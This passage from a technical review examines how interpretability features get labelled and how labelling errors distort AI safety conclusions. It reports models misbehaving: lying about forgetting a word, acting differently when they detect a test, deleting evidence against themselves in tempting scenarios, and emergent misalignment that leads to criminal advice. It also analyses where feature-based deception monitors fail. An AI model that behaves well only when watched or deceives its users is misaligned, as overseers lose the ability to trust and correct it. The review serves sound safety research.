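Automated labelling removes some problems with human raters. The annotators in the BERT study reported patterns at rates that differed almost threefold, and using a single model with a fixed prompt avoids that variation between annotators. The model also does not tire over thousands of features, and labelling each feature in a new context keeps one label from influencing the next. No study here measures how much fatigue harms human labels, so the size of the benefit from avoiding it is uncertain.

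Models also differ in their thresholds. When van der Ben and colleagues gave the same ten texts to Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the reliability of the simulation score across the two models was 0.57 for Pythia and 0.44 for Apertus. Changing the labelling model halfway through a project may introduce the same inconsistency as hiring a second annotator.

The choice of examples seems to matter more than who labels them. For both simulation and detection, scores were much more consistent when two different models labelled the same texts than when one model labelled different texts. A more capable model may notice a subtler pattern in the top ten examples, but it has no more information than a person about the thousands of weaker ones. Jin and colleagues showed the examples to both the model and the human annotators in order from strongest to weakest, so the same first impression could mislead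 both.

Models write better labels on average when they see examples from a feature's whole activation range instead of only the top examples, where it activates most strongly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that a model labelled "the concept of a buffer" from its top examples. With examples from the whole range, the model included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" in the label, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. But a wider sample can also hide a clear pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the label from the top examples scored 0.89 on detection, while the label from the whole range described prepositions, articles and words for quantity, and scored 0.54. A researcher could have the model write both labels and keep whichever scores better on new examples from the whole range.

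### Better ways to write labels

OpenAI tried to correct its labels by looking for counterexamples. GPT-4 proposed texts that might contradict its label, the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them, and GPT-4 revised the label based on the results. This raised the scores. Testing these texts can also show that a label is too broad, which is hard to tell from top-activating examples alone.

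*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each feature several labels instead of one. The method samples 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. A model then writes ten texts that match each label, and the label's score is the chance that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a random text does.

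| Features | Single-label method | PRISM, average label | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column overstates PRISM's performance, because the best of five labels can score well by luck. With ten texts per label, a useless label's score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five useless labels would average about 0.61. The result for GPT-2 XL is far above that, so at least one of the five labels usually describes something real. PRISM shows no advantage for SAE features, perhaps because they have fewer separate meanings to find. But the scores are so low that the test may not suit features that are inactive on most texts.

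PRISM always makes five groups, whether or not the feature has five meanings, so a researcher has to check whether the labels differ. Kopf and colleagues do this by measuring how similar the labels are. They also found that the scores fell to near chance when they shuffled the texts between groups, a useful control that many labelling studies lack. PRISM reads only the top 1% of activations, so it can separate several meanings that activate the feature strongly but will miss any that activate it only at ordinary strength.

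Agents can also choose their own evidence. MAIA, an agent for image models, creates pictures, measures how strongly they activate a neuron, and uses the result to plan its next experiment. Its developers tested it on artificial neurons whose true descriptions they knew. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, which labels a neuron in one step, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had the same tools. In *Beyond Top Activations*, however, people rated labels for real neurons across all kinds of images, and MAIA's were among the two weakest of five methods. Many real neurons may lack the single correct description that artificial neurons have.

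An agent's instructions may matter as much as its ability to run experiments. With basic instructions, the models in Jhaveri and colleagues' study mostly tried examples that fitted their guesses. When Ma and colleagues told their model to look for counterexamples, it found them.

Even a well-tested label can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. They suggest that labels could be written in a more exact form, such as a programming language. A researcher could run such a label on millions of texts without a human or automated judge, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script. However, few concepts are as easy to define exactly as Arabic script.

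## How labelling errors reach safety conclusions

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active while a model answers a customer. Anyone who concludes from this that the model deceived the customer assumes that the label fits this activation and that the model is doing what the label describes. Templeton and colleagues point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and an accurately labelled feature could be active in all three cases. Companies now use labelled features when assessing models before release. The harm a wrong label does there depends on what the researchers infer from it and whether they checked the conclusion without relying on the label.

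### Stories built from several labels

Researchers often explain a model's answer by linking several features. Claude 3 Sonnet completes the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues found that the five features with the largest effect on this answer were "Kobe Bryant", "California", "Capitals", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles Lakers". These labels form a plausible chain of reasoning, but an error in any one of them would make part of the explanation wrong.

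If each label is right with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, the chance that a story resting on ten labels is wholly right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If a story depends on ten labels and their errors are independent, each label must be right about 99% of the time for a researcher to be 90% sure that all ten are right. Some stories still hold with one wrong label. Assuming each label is right 90% of the time, such a story has a 74% chance of being right.

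Errors are unlikely to be independent, because the labels usually come from the same dataset and the same labelling method. Suppose a shared flaw makes all ten labels wrong 5% of the time, and independent errors bring each label's accuracy down to 0.9. The chance that the whole story is right rises to 55%, and it would be 90% if every error were shared. But a shared error makes all ten labels wrong together, and they can still form a coherent story.

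The researchers tested their explanation of the Kobe Bryant example by asking about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The "Kobe Bryant" and "Lakers" features still had large effects and the "California" feature did not, as expected from their labels. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. They also found that only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten that most affected the answer, and that the "Lakers" feature ranked 70th by activation. A researcher who based the explanation on the most strongly active features could therefore have labelled every feature correctly and still described the wrong computation.

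### Alarms for rare behaviour

Suppose a "deception" feature is active in 60% of the transcripts in which a model deceives someone and in 0.5% of the others, and that one transcript in 10,000 contains deception. A million transcripts then include 100 deceptive ones, 60 of which set off the alarm. So do about 5,000 of the 999,900 others. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{60}{60 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.2\%$$

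The feature can still be useful as a filter, because someone who reads the 5,060 flagged transcripts will find 60 of the 100 deceptive ones without reading the other 995,000. But it would be wrong to report all 5,060 as cases of deception.

The same feature would look excellent in a test where one transcript in ten is deceptive, because 93% of its alarms would be right. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% is also hard to achieve on long transcripts. A 5,000-token transcript gives the feature 5,000 chances to fire, so if false activations are independent, just one per million tokens produces that rate.

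Requiring a second feature to agree helps much less when the two features share false alarms. If the second has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 59% of joint alarms are correct. If it is active in half of the innocent transcripts that set off the first, only 1.4% are correct. Two features that both respond to fiction about liars would probably share false alarms in this way.

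Developers already monitor models with features like these. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model), describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and used features for deception, reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". Each of these could describe a topic in the text as easily as the model's own conduct. For example, a transcript about removing a rootkit from a server might activate the last one. In another system card, Anthropic used feature monitoring to follow up cases of deception by omission, and also discussed a model that internally conflated roleplay with deception. This confusion would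 produce false alarms whenever a user asked for a story about a liar.

A label that is simply wrong can do much worse than 0.5%. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used public sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Some features behaved as their labels suggested, but one labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin", and one labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active on a photographer's exposure settings. Another, labelled as being about climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

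Similar labels were also hard to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee-related features from one layer and wrote ten words or phrases that fit each label. The matching feature responded most strongly to its own list in only two of the five cases.

These examples don't give an error rate, because the researchers picked them by hand to show that failures are easy to find. The examples also involved ordinary subjects, and the researchers' dictionaries were far smaller than Anthropic's largest. But a safety monitor could fail in the same way. A team that chose features by searching their labels for "hazard" would have found the feature that responds to photography.

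### Detecting harm without a label

A monitor doesn't need labelled features. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoder features with linear probes for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, with weights learned from examples that people have sorted into harmful and harmless. The final test used unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

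The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This test is relevant to an assumption researchers often make before labelling, that a dictionary contains one feature for the concept they care about. It doesn't measure labelling errors, because no one had to name a feature. But if the dictionary has no such feature, a rater who sees harmful requests among a feature's top examples and labels it "harmful intent" is probably labelling a feature that covers only part of the concept. Smith and colleagues are unsure of the reason. The autoencoder may have failed to learn the concept,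 or the model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single thing.

Reading the features did help the researchers find an accidental difference between the two sets of prompts. One feature separated the sets particularly well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at exposing such flaws in a dataset.

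### What a silent feature proves

Labelled features can also mislead by their silence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model was deceptive in a particular transcript, and the "deception" feature from the earlier example is inactive throughout. The chance of deception is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.995} \approx 9\%$$

The figure would be about 1% if the feature's sensitivity were 95% instead of 60%, and 18% if it were 10%. An investigator who doesn't know the sensitivity can't tell which figure applies, and few studies measure it. Tian and colleagues did, and found that some apparently clear features fail to activate on most examples of what they seem to represent.

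Checking more transcripts may not help, because misses can be correlated. If a model is deceptive in ten transcripts and the feature misses each independently with probability 0.4, it will miss all ten about once in 10,000 times. But the feature may miss 40% of cases because it never activates on one kind of deception, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact. If this model deceives people only in that way, the feature will miss every case, however many transcripts are checked.

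The dictionary may also have no feature for the behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. In an artificial test where Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Both results are reasons to distrust arguments like "we found no feature for X, so the model doesn't represent X".

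Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains a mild version of this inference. During the later stages of training, two features became less active on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One responded to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and the other to jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic called the decline "suggestive of a genuine increase in the model's alignment", which is how closely its conduct fits what its developers intend. But the features would also have become less active if the model had kept its bad tendencies and stopped expressing them in that style. Anthropic also measured the model's behaviour directly, so the conclusion doesn't rest on these two features alone.

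### Having a feature and using it

The best-known alarming-sounding labels are those Templeton and colleagues published in 2024 for safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found most of these features by prompting the model about a concept and looking at which features were active, using automated labels as a guide. They then checked the labels by looking at top-activating examples and by steering the model with the features.

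Steering the "secrecy or discreetness" feature to five times its highest recorded activation led the model to plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. Steering the "unsafe code" feature led it to write a program with a memory bug. These results show that the features can affect the relevant behaviour, but not that the model uses them when nobody is steering it, or that it is inclined to lie. When the researchers turned up a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model produced racist abuse, but they warned that this doesn't mean it would do so in normal operation.

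They made a similar point about the features that were active when they asked the model about itself, which included ones for destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts. A feature for harmful AI might be active because the model is explaining that its training made it harmless. In that case, a headline saying that Claude sees itself as a danger would be wrong even if every label were right. The paper says explicitly that it does not show any of its features to be useful for safety.

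In a case study closer to ordinary behaviour, a user asked the model to forget a word and the model claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a model of this kind. Just before that reply, a feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active. Turning this feature up to twice its maximum made the model admit that it could not forget and reveal the word. Turning up a different feature, for openness and honesty, did the same. The experiment is good evidence that steering can correct this particular untruth, but much weaker evidence that the model was in a dilemma about telling it, because a feature with a quite different label had the same effect.

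### Does the model know it is being tested?

By 2025, Anthropic was using labelled features to help judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it wrote this.

The researchers looked for features that became more active on such tests during training. An automated pipeline had written the labels, and people had replaced some of them. Four features stood out, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The team added six more, including "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". None of the ten labels is "being tested by an AI company", so the researchers had to decide that these concepts together amounted to awareness of a test.

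They then suppressed each feature and ran the model on 100 invented scenarios that offered it a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of these scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any one of the features made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and never in more than 8% or 9%.

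Two of the checks did not rely on labels. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features with equal force reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misbehaviour, so the result was not due just to disturbing the model. The team also made four directions without an autoencoder, by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on a contrasting prompt. One pair of prompts was "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario". Suppressing some of these directions had similar effects.

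The random features are a fairly easy comparison, because most of them probably have nothing to do with the scenarios. A harder comparison would use features that are just as active on the same scenarios but have unrelated labels.

Anthropic also raised the possibility that the suppressed directions combine awareness of testing with ethical behaviour. Suppressing them would then make the model behave worse even if it never noticed a test. The researchers considered this less likely, partly because the features' examples did not seem to be about ethics and the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad conduct. This conclusion relies directly on the interpretation of the features, and someone reading the strongest examples could easily miss an ethical component that appeared only in weaker activations.

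The researchers also tested whether the four features predicted misbehaviour without steering. In a sample of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features' activations only weakly predicted misbehaviour among responses that did not mention testing. The effects of suppression also varied between tests, and on one about financial crimes it caused no misbehaviour.

These results support the modest claim that something related to these features accounts for part of the model's good behaviour in some tests. Anthropic concluded about the same, and noted that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the behaviour, since noticing a test might remind the model of its principles. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* names two of the labels and then says the model "appeared to learn how to recognize when it was being set up". The model's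 responses mention testing so often that the labels are hardly needed to show that it notices tests, but they matter for the further claim that it notices tests without mentioning them.

Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that suppressing similar directions in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, again reduced talk of testing but this time had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua suspects that a change in training made the model rely less on noticing tests. A commenter on the post warns that steering might reduce talk of testing by making a model less likely to say controversial things, which would leave its awareness of being tested intact. Anthropic has continued to use the method, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

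### Choosing features by what they do

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, relied less on labels because they chose features by their effects and named them afterwards. They studied OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset) on bad advice in one narrow area. The model then also gave malicious answers about unrelated things. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

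The researchers compared the average activation of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They took the 1,000 features that had increased the most, turned each one up in the original model, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. People and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, read the top-activating examples and wrote labels only after this selection. The strongest feature's examples were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called the feature "toxic persona".

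Some of the other labels are very vague. One of the ten features is labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and described as a "mixed-genre textual corpus", which would be useless to anyone searching for a cause of misalignment. The feature was included because of its effect on the model.

Several checks support the claim that these features matter:

- Turning up the "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better.
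- The feature's change in activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fine-tuning datasets the researchers examined.
- The feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad. The behavioural test detected misalignment only when the share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for computer code.

The label "toxic persona" has less support. The feature was strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character, and reasoning models trained to give bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Both findings fit a persona, but that reasoning came from o3-mini, not the model whose features the team had labelled. A broader label such as "misalignment" would also be wrong, because turning up the feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Turning up a different feature,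 labelled "sarcasm/satire", did produce factual errors.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four open models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. The researchers also traced the features to a sample of one million web documents from an open training collection, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is some of the best support for the "persona" label, because it links the features that changed behaviour to the kind of text they came from. However, someone still has to read the documents and say what they have in common.

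Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and had a test for it, so they could measure the effect of steering. An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such test. When the researchers repeated the first step without the 44 prompts, using only the fine-tuning data, the "toxic persona" feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But an auditor would have to pick these four out of the hundred by reading their labels.

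Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues remain hopeful about this kind of exploratory work, and cite research by Marks and colleagues as an example. When a hidden objective has been deliberately trained into a model for an audit, the organisers can tell the auditors whether they found it, but nobody can do that for a model whose problems are unknown.

### When steering confirms the wrong label

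A wrong label can pass a steering test, which is the most common defence of a loose label. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that detects the word "wait", which is common in step-by-step reasoning. Turning the feature up would make the model write "wait" more often and might change its style, which an observer could mistake for more careful reasoning. When the researchers turned three supposed reasoning features up to twice their maximum, none improved the model's scores. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it, and accuracy on difficult science questions fell in all three cases. However, they don't treat such scores as a reliable test of the label, because earlier work found that simple interventions on a model's wording can raise scores substantially without engaging its reasoning.

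Their paper also offers a mathematical reason to expect features that follow surface words. Suppose that a model's activity during reasoning has two parts. One is a fixed cue of size *a*, such as the direction for "wait". The other has typical size *b* and is spread at random over *n* other directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. A sparse autoencoder's penalty on total activation, with strength *λ*, reduces every part it keeps and removes the smallest ones entirely. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the second part's energy (its squared size) that survives is at most

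$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With *λ* = 0.4*b*, the limit is 48% for 25 directions, 5% for 100 and 0.3% for 225. If the cue is as large as the other part in total (*a* = *b*), it keeps 64% of its energy however large *n* is. This idealised calculation assumes a perfect dictionary, so it can't predict how often real features have the problem. But deception, like reasoning, takes many forms and often comes with familiar words, so a "deception" feature could easily be responding to those words rather than to deception.

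Steering can also expose a bad label. When Ronge and colleagues turned the "references to coffee" feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A researcher who had only turned the feature up and watched for coffee would probably have accepted the label. The result also depends on how strongly the feature is steered. At one setting, a tennis feature changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only a higher setting produced tennis. A researcher who can choose the setting after seeing the output is likely to find one that fits the label.

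### What survives without the label

A reader can test how much a conclusion depends on a feature's label by replacing the label with the feature's number and checking how much of the conclusion still follows.

| Finding without the label | What the label adds | Other evidence for the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Turning one feature up makes GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down reverses this in fine-tuned versions | The model is playing a toxic character | Jailbreak examples, another model's written reasoning, and web documents traced from similar features |
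| Suppressing certain features makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in some tests | It behaved well because it noticed the test | Directions made from contrasting prompts, and weak prediction of unsteered behaviour |
| Turning one feature up makes Claude 3 Sonnet plan a lie | The model uses this feature when it chooses to keep secrets | Top examples about secrecy |
| Certain features are more active on reasoning than on web text | The features represent reasoning | None that survived testing |

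The findings in the first column would still hold even if every label were wrong, and for some purposes they are enough. For example, a developer who wants to reverse emergent misalignment can turn down feature 10 without knowing what it means. Ronge and colleagues argue that safety work should concentrate on such effects, much as regulators approve a drug based on its effects on patients without fully understanding how it works.

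A monitor checks whether a feature becomes active without changing it, so its value depends on how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases. Steering a feature to five times its maximum activation measures neither rate, so steering results don't support using the feature as a monitor. A developer who wants to rely on a "deception" alarm needs transcripts that people have checked for deception without seeing the feature's activations, including a large random sample in which the feature was inactive.
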